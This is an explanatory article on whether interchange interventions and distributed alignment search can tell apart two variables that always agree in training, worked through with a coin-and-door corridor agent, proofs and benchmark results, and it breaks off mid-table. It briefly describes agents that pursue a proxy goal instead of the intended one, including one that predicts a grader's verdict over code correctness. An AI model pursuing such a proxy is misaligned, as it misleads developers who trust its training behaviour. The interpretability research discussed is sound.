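# Can interchange interventions tell apart two variables that always agree in training?

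## The problem and the method

In an interchange intervention, an experimenter runs a neural network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the values that part had on another input, and checks how the output changes. Researchers use these interventions to find out which variable a network computes with. The question here is what they can show when two candidate variables, such as the goal a developer intended and a proxy for it, agree on every training input.

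Interchange interventions cannot tell apart two variables that always agree in training if they use only training inputs. Both variables predict the same output after every swap, so both get the same score. The experiments can still find a part of the internal state that controls the output, but identifying which variable that part represents requires either an input on which the variables differ or an assumption about how the network represents them.

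### An agent with two possible goals

Suppose an agent starts each training episode in the middle of a corridor, with a coin and a door together at one end, either left or right. The agent earns a reward for reaching the coin, and after training it always walks to the correct end. It may be following the coin, as its developers wanted, or the door, which has worked just as well so far.

The coin's side and the door's side are *perfectly correlated variables*, meaning that on every training input the value of each determines the value of the other. The training set contains no *distinguishing inputs*, which are inputs where the two values don't match, such as a corridor with the coin on the left and the door on the right.

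A coin-follower and a door-follower take the same steps in every training episode, so no record of those episodes can show which one an agent is. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call this goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if, under every training distribution, both objectives have the same set of optimal policies. They prove that if a training method can return any agent that is optimal in such an environment, it can return one that pursues the wrong objective elsewhere. The proof shows only that this can happen. A real training process may well favour coins or doors, but the agent's behaviour in training wouldn't show which. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced a real case with the video game CoinRun. They trained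 an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, and it mostly ignored the coin once they moved it.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the same behaviour can be consistent with many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. For example, an agent that wants to reach a door behaves exactly like an agent that wants a coin and believes that coins are always beside doors.

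In the corridor, the obvious remedy is to move the door. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the conditions under which behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal. One is that the observer can design environments and watch the agent in them. The others are also strong, namely full observability, optimal pursuit of the goal, and perfect generalisation to new environments. Outside toy examples, the right environment can be hard to build. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that learns to judge computer code from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the agent may have learned to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say about it. These predictions differ only on code whose faults the engineer cannot see, and someone has to know about such a fault before they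 can use it as a test.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour, whereas ordinary evaluation observes only the outputs. Two agents that act alike may differ internally, and an interchange intervention is a way to look for the difference.

### States, models and swaps

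A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. The *internal state*, written h, is that list at one chosen point in the network. If it has d numbers, it is a vector in d-dimensional space. In BERT, an early language model, d is 768 for each word or word-piece.

A *direction* in that space is a unit vector u, and the state's value along it is the weighted sum u·h. A single number in the list (a neuron) is the special case where all the weight is on one entry. Several directions together span a *subspace*, and k perpendicular unit vectors span a k-dimensional one. Directions matter because a network may spread one quantity over many neurons and use one neuron for several quantities.

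The method compares the network with a *high-level model*, a small causal model with named variables that someone proposes as a description of what the network computes. For the corridor, one such model has the variable "coin's side" and the rule "walk to the coin's side". A competing model has the variable "door's side" and the rule "walk to the door's side". An *alignment* assigns each high-level variable to a part of the network's internal state.

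The Stanford AI Lab explains the test with a network that adds three numbers. The high-level model proposes that the network adds the first two numbers, keeps that subtotal, and then adds the third. Suppose the *base input*, whose run the experimenter will alter, is 1, 3, 5, and the *source input*, whose run supplies the copied values, is 4, 5, 6. The model gives 9 for the base and 15 for the source, with subtotals of 4 and 9. Replacing the base's subtotal with the source's gives 9 + 5 = 14. This is the *counterfactual label*, the output that the high-level model predicts after the swap. The experimenter then does the same to the network, copying the value of the neuron that supposedly holds the subtotal from the source run into the base run. An output of 14 is good evidence for the alignment because it is the answer to neither input, so the network is unlikely to have produced it by copying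 the source's whole answer.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the counterfactual label. A score of 1 means every swap had the predicted result, and guessing between two equally common outputs scores about 0.5.

Interchange interventions are also called activation patching, though Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods, that people also use that name for setting activations to zero or adding noise to them. An interchange intervention sets a part of the model only to values that part actually takes on some input.

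### Distributed alignment search

An interchange intervention requires choosing which part of the state to swap, and a bad choice can make a true hypothesis look false. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a network of two hidden neurons that computes "p and q". Inputs are 0 for false and 1 for true. The first layer rotates the input pair by 20 degrees, and the output is the sum of the two neurons minus 1.8. A positive output means "true".

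Suppose the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, true), with hidden states (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). The high-level model has a variable that stores p. Replacing its value in the base with the source's value gives "true and true", so the counterfactual label is "true". Copying the first neuron from the source into the base gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network's output is "false". The network keeps p and q separate, but along directions rotated from the neuron axes. Undoing the rotation turns the two states into (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base and then redoing the rotation gives 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, so the output is "true".

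Nobody knows the angle in advance for a trained network. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which the same paper introduced, learns it. The experimenter fixes a layer and a number k of dimensions, and starts from a random d × d orthogonal matrix Q, which is a rotation of the state space (possibly with a reflection). Call its first k columns P. For each pair of inputs, DAS then goes through these steps:

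1. Run the network on the base and on the source, and rotate both internal states, h_b and h_s, into the new coordinates by computing Qᵀh_b and Qᵀh_s.
2. Overwrite the first k coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the rotated source state.
3. Rotate the result back with Q and let the network finish the base run from there.
4. Compare the network's output with the counterfactual label, and adjust Q by gradient descent so that the mismatch shrinks.

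Only Q changes during the search. The network and the high-level model stay frozen.

The first three steps collapse into one formula for the patched state:

h_patched = h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

The bracket is the difference between the two states. Pᵀ measures that difference along the k chosen directions, and P turns the k measurements back into a vector of the original size, which the formula adds to the base state. Everything perpendicular to the chosen directions stays as it was in the base run. If k equals d, the patch replaces the whole state, and the network gives the source's answer as long as nothing else from the base run feeds into the later layers. The formula doesn't use the columns of Q beyond the first k, so they don't need to be learned. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for separating attributes such as a city's country and its continent, therefore trains only the k vectors. *ReFT*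 (2024), which adapts the operation to fine-tuning language models, writes the same formula with R for Pᵀ.

The high-level variable enters this procedure only through the counterfactual labels, so DAS has no other information about what a "coin" or a "subtotal" is. The labels come from a dataset that the experimenter builds with the high-level model. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) gives an example of a useful entry, in which the language model Alpaca must determine whether an amount of money falls within a bracket. In the base, the amount is $1.50 and the bracket is $2.50 to $7.50. In the source, the amount is $9.50 and the bracket is $3.50 to $8.50. The right answer to both is "no", because the first amount is too low and the second is too high. The high-level variable is "the amount is above the lower bound", which is false in the base and true in the source. Replacing the base's value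 with the source's makes the counterfactual label "yes". If the experimenter swapped "the amount is below the upper bound" instead, the label would stay "no". The pair can distinguish these two variables because the source makes one true and the other false.

The available source inputs matter more than how the experimenter pairs them with base inputs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) measured the two effects separately on a counterfactual dataset. Shuffling the pairs lowered accuracy by 0.07 points under one training target and 1.34 under another, while giving up the dataset's own pool of source inputs lowered it by 5.63. In the corridor, the pool is the problem, because no training episode has the coin at one end and the door at the other. Geiger and colleagues list, among the prerequisites for DAS, the ability to sample base and source inputs that differ in the values of the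 high-level variables. Two corridor episodes can differ in the coin's side and the door's side together, but never in just one of them.

When the inputs vary enough, DAS can distinguish hypotheses that predict the same behaviour. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to say whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. One high-level model first works out whether each pair is equal. Another stores only the identity of the first object and computes everything else in the final step. Both models solve the task perfectly, so we can't tell them apart from the network's answers. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, using 8 dimensions for each high-level variable, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for the equality model and 0.52, about chance, for the first-object model. For the equality model, a brute-force search over groups of neurons found a best alignment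 with an IIA of 0.60.

DAS remains a strong method, so the trouble with correlated variables is not evidence of a weak search. Mueller and colleagues found it the best of the methods they compared for locating causal variables. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* reports in its November 2026 results that DAS beat the paper's new method on the *RAVEL* benchmark for every model and variable measured.

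### One interchange by hand

The corridor agent needs only a very small network. Let its internal state be h = (a, b), where a is the coin's side and b is the door's side, each −1 for left and +1 for right. The output is a *readout*, a weighted sum z = w₁a + w₂b. The agent walks right if z is positive and left if z is negative.

In training, a always equals b, so z = (w₁ + w₂)a and any weights with a positive sum give perfect behaviour. With weights (1, 0) the agent follows the coin, and with (0, 1) it follows the door. With (0.7, 0.3) it uses both, but would follow the coin if the two disagreed.

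Take as base an episode with everything on the left, h_b = (−1, −1), and as source one with everything on the right, h_s = (+1, +1). The hypothesis is that the agent follows the coin and that the first coordinate holds the coin's side. So k = 1 and P is the single column (1, 0)ᵀ. The difference h_s − h_b is (2, 2), of which PPᵀ keeps (2, 0), and the patched state is

(−1, −1) + (2, 0) = (+1, −1).

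The high-level model now has the coin on the right, so the counterfactual label is "right". A coin-follower computes z = +1 and walks right, as predicted, but a door-follower computes z = −1 and walks left, so the hypothesis fails for it.

The state (+1, −1) is a *mixed state*, with the coin's side from the source and the door's side from the base. No training input produces it, though both runs that went into it were ordinary training runs. Using the swap to tell a coin-follower from a door-follower, without any input that distinguishes them, requires knowing that the first coordinate holds the coin's side. The toy's author knows this, but in a trained network the coordinates are unlabelled. On training inputs, the experimenter sees a number that is +1 when the coin is on the right, which is also when the door is on the right.

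We can run the experiment again on the coin-follower, now with the hypothesis that it follows the door and that the first coordinate holds the door's side. P and the patched state are the same as before. The source has its door on the right, so the label is again "right", and the agent again walks right. The false hypothesis therefore passes the test with the same score.

### Three questions

A conclusion is *identifiable* if the available evidence fixes it uniquely, up to differences that do not matter for the question. The word comes from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if the data could in principle determine it. DAS may return a P with differently rotated columns on each run, but as long as the columns span the same subspace, PPᵀ and every patched state stay the same. Swapping the codes −1 and +1 throughout does not matter either. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal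 Meaning?* (2026) gives a formal version, in which two abstractions that group the low-level states in the same way differ only in how they label the high-level values. On training inputs alone, "coin's side" and "door's side" are two sets of labels for one grouping. The difference between them matters only for inputs outside training, and the purpose of the test is to learn about those inputs.

It helps to keep three questions apart.

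*Which variable drives the output?* The answer depends on whether the agent would change course if the coin moved and the door stayed put. In the toy example, the readout weights determine this. Anyone who can set up an episode that separates the coin from the door can test it by observing the agent's behaviour, without examining the network's internals.

Interchange interventions most directly address where a network stores a variable. The answer is a subspace, but it may not be unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation by enumeration. For a network that computed "exclusive or" with two hidden layers of three neurons, they tried two candidate algorithms. Both had perfect implementations in the network, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, and each had them in several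 places. A perfect score can therefore leave both the algorithm and its location undetermined, even when the task has only four possible inputs and the tester has all of them. These networks are tiny, so the result does not show how often large models have the same problem.

Even after finding the coordinate that steers the agent, the experimenter must still determine what it represents. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe how an interchange analysis gives meaning to an internal value by taking an input that produces it and reading off the high-level variable's value on that input. Values that no input produces get no meaning. By this rule, the value +1 in the first coordinate means "coin on the right" under one model and "door on the right" under the other, and both readings fit every training input. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) likewise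 defines a restricted form of abstraction for practical cases where one can check the match only on states that arise from the network itself.

An experimenter who has both the location and the name can work out what drives the output. The location alone supports only the weaker claim that this coordinate controls which way the agent walks. An experimenter who calls it the coin coordinate is also predicting its value when the coin is on the left and the door is on the right.

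## Writing out what each hypothesis predicts

Before running any swaps, an experimenter can list the counterfactual label that each high-level model gives for every pair of base and source, and check whether the swaps could distinguish the two hypotheses. If the two lists are identical, no result from the network can favour one model over the other.

Adding a lamp that is green or red makes the corridor exercise less trivial. The agent now earns its reward by walking to the coin when the lamp is green and away from it when the lamp is red. The coin and the door are still always at the same end. One model computes the answer from the coin's side and the lamp, and the other from the door's side and the lamp. The table shows the labels after the source's side replaces the base's and the lamp keeps its base value.

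| Base | Source | Label, coin model | Label, door model |
|---|---|---|---|
| both left, green | both right, green | right | right |
| both left, green | both right, red | right | right |
| both right, green | both left, red | left | left |
| both left, red | both right, green | left | left |
| both left, green | coin left, door right, green | left | right |

In the second row, the label "right" is not the answer to either input, so the swap is a demanding test of whether the network represents the side separately from the lamp. But the coin model and the door model predict the same result, so the test can't tell them apart. The four kinds of training episode give 16 ordered pairs, and the two models agree on all of them. They disagree only in the last row, where the source is not a training episode.

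### Why the labels coincide

The agreement doesn't depend on the details of the corridor. Let D be the set of available inputs, and let A(x), B(x) and C(x) be the values of three high-level variables on an input x. A and B are the two candidates, and C stands for everything else that matters, such as the lamp. The two models' rules are Y = f(A, C) and Y = f(B, C), with the same function f. Suppose A(x) = B(x) for every x in D.

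Take any base b and source s from D. Replacing A in the first model gives the label

f(A(s), C(b)),

and replacing B in the other model gives

f(B(s), C(b)).

Since s is in D, A(s) = B(s), so the labels are equal. Replacing C instead gives f(A(b), C(s)) and f(B(b), C(s)), which are equal because b is in D.

The result also holds for DAS, because the search uses the high-level model only for its labels. If two variables give the same labels, they also give the same loss for every rotation Q. Two searches that start from the same matrix and process the pairs in the same order therefore end with the same rotation, whichever variable the experimenter meant to find.

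IIA also depends on the high-level model only through the labels, so the two models have the same IIA under any given alignment, whether it is learned or chosen by hand, linear or nonlinear. If "coin" scores 1, so does "door". *PLOT* (2026), a paper on locating high-level variables in networks, makes the general point that a high IIA supports a proposed correspondence on the evaluated pairs but doesn't by itself establish an exact abstraction.

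The proof assumes that both models use the same f, and the result can be misleading if they don't. Suppose the lamp is red in training only when the coin and the door are on the left. No episode then shows what to do when they are on the right and the lamp is red. An experimenter might write the coin model so that the agent walks away in that case, and the door model so that it walks towards the door. The models then give different labels when a right-hand source is put into a red base, so one will score higher. This difference comes from their rules for red lamps, and it disappears when both models use the same rule.

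When the experimenter swaps the candidate variable, the proof uses A = B only on the source. If a distinguishing input serves only as a base, the labels stay equal because the swap overwrites the one value on which the models differ. Such a swap can therefore separate the models only if the distinguishing input is the source.

### Variables that are relabellings of each other

Two variables can carry the same information without having the same values. Suppose the floor is blue whenever the coin is on the left and yellow whenever it is on the right. Then B(x) = φ(A(x)), where φ turns "left" into "blue" and "right" into "yellow". The rival model must translate the colour back into a side before applying the rule, so it reads Y = f(φ⁻¹(B), C). Its label after a swap is

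f(φ⁻¹(B(s)), C(b)) = f(A(s), C(b)),

the same as before. The translation φ has to be one-to-one only on values that occur in D. If the floor turns green in some corridor outside training, that has no effect on the argument.

Some labels can coincide even when only one variable determines the other. Say the corridor has numbered tiles and the coin may lie on any of several tiles at each end. The tile number determines the side, but not the reverse. A model that stores the tile number and uses it only to work out the side gives the same labels as a model that stores the side, as long as the experimenter swaps the whole variable.

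Something like this happened in an experiment by Geiger and colleagues on a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in a single word. DAS found a 256-dimensional subspace in the ninth layer that reached an IIA of 1.00 for the variable "the first word entails the second", as "dog" entails "mammal". They then learned a second rotation inside that subspace and found a part that stored the identity of one word, with an IIA of 0.98. They concluded that the apparent representation of entailment was a data structure holding the identities of the two words. When they repeated this second step on their network for comparing pairs of objects, the IIA was 0.51 at best, so that network seemed to store the equality relation itself.

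A variable had thus scored perfectly even though its name was at least misleading, and a further swap exposed the problem. This was possible because a relation between two words has parts that an experimenter can swap one at a time. "Coin's side" and "door's side" have no such parts to swap on training inputs, since each is a single binary value and each determines the other. Variables that are only partly correlated are easier to tell apart, because some training inputs already separate them.

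### A valid abstraction with the wrong cause

When two variables always agree, a high-level model can even misidentify one that has no effect as the cause. The LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* constructs a case with two binary inputs, X1 and X2, that are always equal. In the underlying system, X1 determines an intermediate variable X3, which determines the output X5. X2 has no influence on the output. The proposed high-level model is a chain, Y1 → Y2 → Y3, with Y1 aligned to X2, Y2 to X3, and Y3 to X5.

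This alignment assigns the role of the cause to the irrelevant input. It still satisfies the post's formal definition of a causal abstraction, which requires interventions on the intermediate variable to have matching effects in both models for every permitted input. The effects match on the permitted inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1). On (1, 0), the high-level model predicts an output of 0, but the system outputs 1.

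A natural objection is that the model was only meant to describe inputs where X1 = X2, where it makes no mistakes. The post replies that the purpose of looking inside a system is to learn how it works, and that someone who had learned this could predict what it does on (1, 0). As a compromise, a commenter proposes that an explanation state the condition under which it holds, here x1 = x2. That seems right as a rule for reporting, because it turns a false general claim into a true limited one. But it doesn't help predict what the agent will do when the coin and the door no longer coincide, because the condition excludes those cases.

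Another commenter points out that the problem is general. For any abstraction that holds on a limited set of inputs, one can build an underlying system where it holds on those inputs but fails on a new one. Concluding that the abstraction holds on new inputs therefore always requires some assumption about the system.

### More episodes of the same kind

A larger training set doesn't help if it contains only the same combinations. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) formalize this for models with binary variables in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. They treat each rule as a lookup table with one entry for every combination of its inputs' values. Without noise, a model fits the data perfectly if and only if it has the correct value in every entry the data have reached. The other entries can hold either value, so m unreached entries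 leave 2^m models that fit. More data will determine some of these entries, but not those that the data source never reaches.

In the original corridor, without the lamp, the agent's rule has four entries. Training reaches "both left" and "both right", and never reaches the two mixed combinations. So 2² = 4 rules survive:

| Rule | Coin left, door right | Coin right, door left |
|---|---|---|
| follow the coin | left | right |
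| follow the door | right | left |
| walk right only if both are on the right (AND) | left | left |
| walk right if either is on the right (OR) | right | right |

The list is a useful corrective to the framing of coin against door, because two of the four rules use both objects.

Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove a lower bound on error. Suppose two surviving models disagree on a share r of the interventions of interest. A learner with only observational data must give the same response whichever model is true. Wherever the models disagree, that response is wrong under at least one of them, so under one of the two models the learner is wrong on at least r/2 of the interventions. More samples don't lower this bound. If the interventions of interest are those that move just one object to the other end, the coin rule and the door rule always disagree, so r is 1 and in the worst case the learner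 is wrong at least half the time.

The experimenters also trained image classifiers on three-digit pictures in which ink colour was correlated with the size of the digit. After 60,000 examples, the networks made no errors on held-out pictures of the same kind. When the experimenters edited a single digit, the networks disagreed with labels based on the digits' shapes in 26% of cases. Labels based on colour disagreed with the shape labels equally often. The held-out test could not reveal this disagreement because its pictures had the same correlation as the training pictures.

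The theorem applies to learners that only observe. An experimenter who patches a network can also see the effects of intervening, so swaps between training inputs can reveal something about how the network combines two correlated variables.

### Models that contain both variables

The proof that the labels coincide covers models with one of the two candidates in them. A model may also contain both, with a rule Y = g(A, B) and a separate place in the network for each. Replacing A alone then gives the label

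g(A(s), B(b)).

If everything is on the right in the source and on the left in the base, this is g(right, left), a prediction about a mixed state. Patching can therefore show how the later part of the network responds to such a state, which observing the agent in training cannot show.

Give the small agent with internal state (a, b) a new readout,

z = a + b − 1,

and let it walk right if z is positive, as before. On training episodes it behaves perfectly, since (−1, −1) gives −3 and (+1, +1) gives +1. Copying only a from a right-hand source into a left-hand base produces (+1, −1), and z is −1, so the agent still walks left. Copying both coordinates produces (+1, +1), and the agent walks right.

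The next table lists every swap between different episodes and compares the agent's choice with the predictions of three two-variable models. All three models align the coin with a and the door with b.

| Base → source | Copied | Patched state | z | Agent walks | AND model | Coin rule | Door rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left → right | a | (+1, −1) | −1 | left | left | right | left |
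| left → right | b | (−1, +1) | −1 | left | left | left | right |
| left → right | a and b | (+1, +1) | +1 | right | right | right | right |
| right → left | a | (−1, +1) | −1 | left | left | left | right |
| right → left | b | (+1, −1) | −1 | left | left | right | left |
| right → left | a and b | (−1, −1) | −3 | left | left | left | left |

The AND model's predictions are correct in all six rows, and trivially correct when base and source are the same, so its IIA is 100%. The coin rule and the door rule each fail in two rows. Although all the inputs were ordinary training inputs, the experiment ruled out the claim that one coordinate alone controls the agent. It did not establish whether the network's response to an artificial state is a good guide to how it normally works.

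A much simpler model also reaches 100%. It has one variable, "the side where the coin and the door are", and the agent walks to that side. The variable occupies both coordinates, so the experimenter can swap it only by copying a and b together. In the two rows where both are copied, the agent walks to the source's side, as the model predicts.

The two perfect scores don't contradict each other, because the single-variable model is a coarser description of the same agent, obtained by merging a with b. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues describe an operation called *variable merge*, which turns several variables into one whose values are the combinations of theirs. *Value merge* then treats some of those values as the same. They show that any alignment between a detailed model and a simpler one amounts to dropping some variables, merging others, and merging values.

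The two scores rest on different tests. The AND model makes a prediction about (+1, −1) that could have been wrong, while the merged model makes none because no training input produces that state. The merged model's score also depends on where the experimenter locates its variable. If the experimenter assigns it to coordinate a alone, the model fails when a right-hand source goes into a left-hand base, and its IIA over the four ordered pairs drops to 75%. To interpret a report of "100% IIA", readers therefore need to know which parts of the state the experimenter swapped separately.

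### Exchanging the names

We can learn a good deal about the coordinates a and b from the AND experiment, but not which of them is the coin. This is because any two-variable model with rule g, in which A is at location a and B is at location b, has a counterpart with the names exchanged. The second model has B at location a and A at location b, and it uses the rule g′(A, B) = g(B, A), so each location keeps its role in the calculation.

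Now copy location a from the source. The original model gives the label g(A(s), B(b)). In the renamed model, location a holds B, so B takes the source's value and A keeps the base's value. The label is

g′(A(b), B(s)) = g(B(s), A(b)) = g(A(s), B(b)).

The last step holds because A and B are equal on both inputs. The same calculation works for location b and for copying the two locations from two different sources. So no interchange between training inputs can provide evidence for one set of names over the other, however many mixed states it creates.

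For an agent with the readout z = a, swapping the names matters, because one naming describes an agent that follows the coin and the other describes an agent that follows the door. The swap looks harmless for the AND agent, because "both on the right" means the same in either order.

But this is harmless only if one coordinate holds the coin's side and the other holds the door's, and the training inputs don't establish that either. Both coordinates might hold the coin's side. In a corridor with the coin on the right and the door on the left, the internal state would be (+1, +1), and the agent would walk to the coin. If both held the door's side, the agent would walk to the door. The readout is a + b − 1 in every case, and every swap in the table gives the same result. The experiment therefore shows how the agent combines its two internal values, but not how it computes them in corridors it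 wasn't trained on.

Geiger and colleagues note that their rule for giving internal values a meaning breaks down if two inputs produce the same internal value but differ in the high-level variable, in which case the proposed abstraction fails. This gives a way to test whether a coordinate represents the coin's side or the door's. Suppose coordinate a is +1 in a training episode with everything on the right, and also +1 in a new corridor with the coin on the left and the door on the right. Then a can't represent the coin's side. Because the coin and door are always on the same side in training, training inputs can't rule out one variable this way without also ruling out the other.

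### Recovering variables that only change together

A related question in causal representation learning, which tries to recover hidden variables from data, is how much one can recover if some variables only ever change together. Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, consider hidden variables that generate each observation, such as the positions of objects in a picture. The learner gets pairs of observations from before and after an intervention, but isn't told which variables the intervention targeted.

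Their main theorem guarantees recovery of the hidden model up to *blocks* of variables, along with the causal arrows between blocks. An intervention affects its targets and every variable downstream of them. Two variables belong to the same block if, for every possible set of targets, the intervention affects both or neither.

The paper's example has five variables, and the interventions target {3}, {3, 4} or {4, 5}. Variable 4 is downstream of 3, so the first two kinds of intervention both leave {1, 2, 5} unchanged. The third leaves {1, 2} unchanged. Variables 1 and 2 are in both unchanged sets, 5 is in only one, and 3 and 4 are in neither, so the blocks are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}. The learner can isolate variable 5 even though no intervention targets it alone.

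If the coin and the door are the only hidden variables and every intervention targets both, the single list is empty and the theorem guarantees only the block {coin, door}. If the door's position doesn't depend on the coin's, adding interventions that move only the coin gives a list that contains the door but not the coin, which is enough to split the block. This result illustrates well what distinguishing inputs provide in the corridor.

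It is only a picture, because the theorem's assumptions exclude the corridor:

- The causal graph must account for every conditional independence among the hidden variables (*faithfulness*).
- The random influences on the variables must have continuous distributions with a density, and the causal rules must be smooth.
- The map from hidden variables to observations must be smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.

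If A always equals B, the pair lies on a line in the plane and so has no density over the plane, which violates the continuity assumption. Exact equality also creates independences that the graph doesn't show, since once A is known, B adds no information about anything else. In the theorem's setting, an intervention on both variables gives them values that almost surely differ, whereas in the corridor they never differ.

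The theorem also guarantees only a minimum, so it doesn't prove that the variables in a block are inseparable. A second theorem in the paper sometimes recovers more. In the five-variable example, it recovers variable 3 by itself if that variable is a single real number, because 3 is the only target shared by the two interventions that leave {1, 2, 5} alone. The proof of impossibility in the corridor relies on the equal labels, and Li and colleagues' result can't replace it.

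Li and colleagues mention activation patching as one way to generate before-and-after pairs. But they also assume that each intervention cleanly replaces the values of some set of hidden variables, and an experimenter who patches a subspace of a trained network can't take this for granted. The experimenter knows exactly which numbers changed, but is still trying to find out whether those numbers are a variable at all.

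### Which changes of coordinates are harmless

Even if the evidence supports a block that holds the coin and the door together, the coin's place within the block can remain undetermined. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* starts from a low-level model whose coordinates fall into fixed blocks, with one high-level variable computed from each block. It shows that an invertible change of coordinates preserves every abstraction of this form exactly when it consists of an invertible change within each block, followed by a rearrangement of the coordinates that carries the names of the blocks along with them.

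The paper uses two binary variables in separate blocks to illustrate a change that breaks one. The change replaces (x₁, x₂) with (x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₂), where ⊕ is "exclusive or" and gives 1 when the two values differ. If x₁ is the coin's side and x₂ is the door's side, the new coordinates are "do the coin and the door disagree?" and "door's side". Setting the coin to 0 in the old coordinates now means copying the door's side into the first new coordinate, rather than fixing a coordinate at a constant value. The coin's side also depends on both new coordinates.

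If the coin and the door share one block, the same change of coordinates happens within that block and is harmless under the theorem. An abstraction built on the whole block works equally well with either pair of coordinates. The "disagree" coordinate is always 0 on training inputs, so the data would not make it look odd. Evidence for the merged block is therefore no reason to expect a coin coordinate inside it.

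The guarantee is about all abstractions on the given blocks at once, so a particular one may still hold after a change outside the permitted class. In another example from the paper, four binary variables form two blocks, and each high-level variable is the "exclusive or" of its block. Adding x₃ to both members of the first block mixes the blocks, but the two additions cancel and the high-level variables stay the same.

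The theorem assumes deterministic models, known blocks, an exact abstraction, and interventions that set whole blocks. In a trained network, the experimenter still has to find the blocks, and the abstraction is usually approximate. The theorem also moves the names together with the blocks, so it can't establish whether the names were right to begin with.

In the paper's own experiment, the names came from examples labelled with the true concept values. The experimenters trained small autoencoders, networks that compress data and reconstruct it, on synthetic data with two hidden concepts. To decide which block held which concept, they tried both assignments and kept the one that predicted the labels better. The choice was clear because the data generator drew the two concepts independently and neither block could predict the other's concept. Edits to a named block then carried over to four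 separately trained autoencoders with little error. If the two concepts had been equal in every labelled example, both assignments would have predicted the labels equally well.

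## Checking whether the variables are really inseparable in the data

The proof that two models give the same labels applies only when their variables match one to one on every available input. Researchers sometimes treat two variables as inseparable on weaker grounds, such as that one determines the other or that both predict the same behaviour. In some of those cases, swaps between ordinary inputs can still tell the variables apart.

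### The table of value pairs

To find out, take every input that could serve as a base or a source, work out the value of each candidate variable on it, and count the combinations. A thousand corridor episodes might give this table:

| | Door left | Door right |
|---|---|---|
| Coin left | 503 | 0 |
| Coin right | 0 | 497 |

Each row and each column has one occupied cell, so the values match one to one and the proof applies.

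Now suppose that three of the thousand episodes had the coin on the left and the door on the right. The variables would be separable, but the usual scores would barely show it. If the experimenter pairs episodes at random, only 0.3% of the swaps have one of those three as their source, so the coin model's IIA and the door model's IIA can differ by at most 0.3 percentage points. It would be better to use the three episodes as sources for many different bases and report those swaps separately.

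Mueller and colleagues warn that naive sampling of source inputs can leave out crucial cases or include too few of them. One of their tasks is two-digit addition, where the variable is whether the units digits produce a carry. With a random source, swapping the carry should change the answer only about half the time. They therefore added pairs such as 17 + 75 with 11 + 71, which have the same tens digits but differ in the carry.

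The table should also include any other variable that the models use, because the coin and the door might always agree under a green lamp but not under a red one. The experimenter also has to be able to work out both values for each input. For the agent that judges computer code, an empty cell may mean only that nobody has recognised the inputs that belong in it.

Four patterns are worth looking for:

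| Pattern in the data | Example | What swaps between available inputs can test |
|---|---|---|
| Values match one to one | Coin's side and door's side | Whether part of the state carries the shared information, but not which variable it represents |
| One variable fixes the other, but not the reverse | A city's country and its continent | Whether part of the state carries more than the coarser variable, if some output depends on the finer one |
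| One variable never changes | The corner of a maze | Only hypotheses about the variable that does change |
| Values differ, but both variables always give the same output | A person's place in a list and their name | Which variable the network uses, if the swap makes them predict different outputs |

### Country and continent

A city's country determines its continent, but a continent has many countries. If Paris is the base and Berlin the source, the country changes but the continent stays the same. No two cities share a country but differ in continent.

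That is enough to separate the two variables only if some output depends on the country. In the corridor with numbered tiles, no output depended on the exact tile. A language model can answer questions about either a city's country or its continent, and the benchmark *RAVEL* uses this. It has 3,552 cities with six attributes each: country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone.

The benchmark scores a proposed part of the state with two tests. Suppose the part is meant to hold the continent, the base is a prompt about Paris and the source is a sentence about Tokyo. The *Cause* test prompts the model for the continent of Paris after the swap, and the answer should change from Europe to Asia. The *Iso* test (for "isolate") uses a question about another attribute, such as the language people speak in Paris, and the answer should still be French. The overall score is the average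 of the two. Both tests are necessary because copying the entire state would pass the *Cause* test but also change every other attribute.

When attributes are related, the Iso test puts the model in a mixed state. After a successful continent swap from Tokyo to Paris, the model should place Paris in both Asia and France, a combination no real city has. If the model fails, the test can't show whether the swapped part also carried the country or the later layers responded oddly to an impossible combination.

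A similar difficulty arises in the other direction. If the experimenter swaps the country from Tokyo into Paris and asks for the continent, *RAVEL*'s label is still Europe. A network that stored only the country and derived the continent from it would answer Asia and be marked wrong. With Berlin as the source, the predicted answer is Europe whether the network stores the continent separately or derives it. An Iso score for country therefore depends on the assumption that the network stores the two attributes separately. *RAVEL* acknowledges this choice, contrasting its focus on separating attributes with benchmarks that consider what one attribute implies about another.

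The experimenters tested Llama2-7B, a 32-layer language model, on cities they had not used in the search. They compared ordinary DAS with a multi-task version they introduced. The table gives the percentage of swaps that passed each test.

| Target attribute | DAS, Cause | DAS, Iso | Multi-task DAS, Cause | Multi-task DAS, Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
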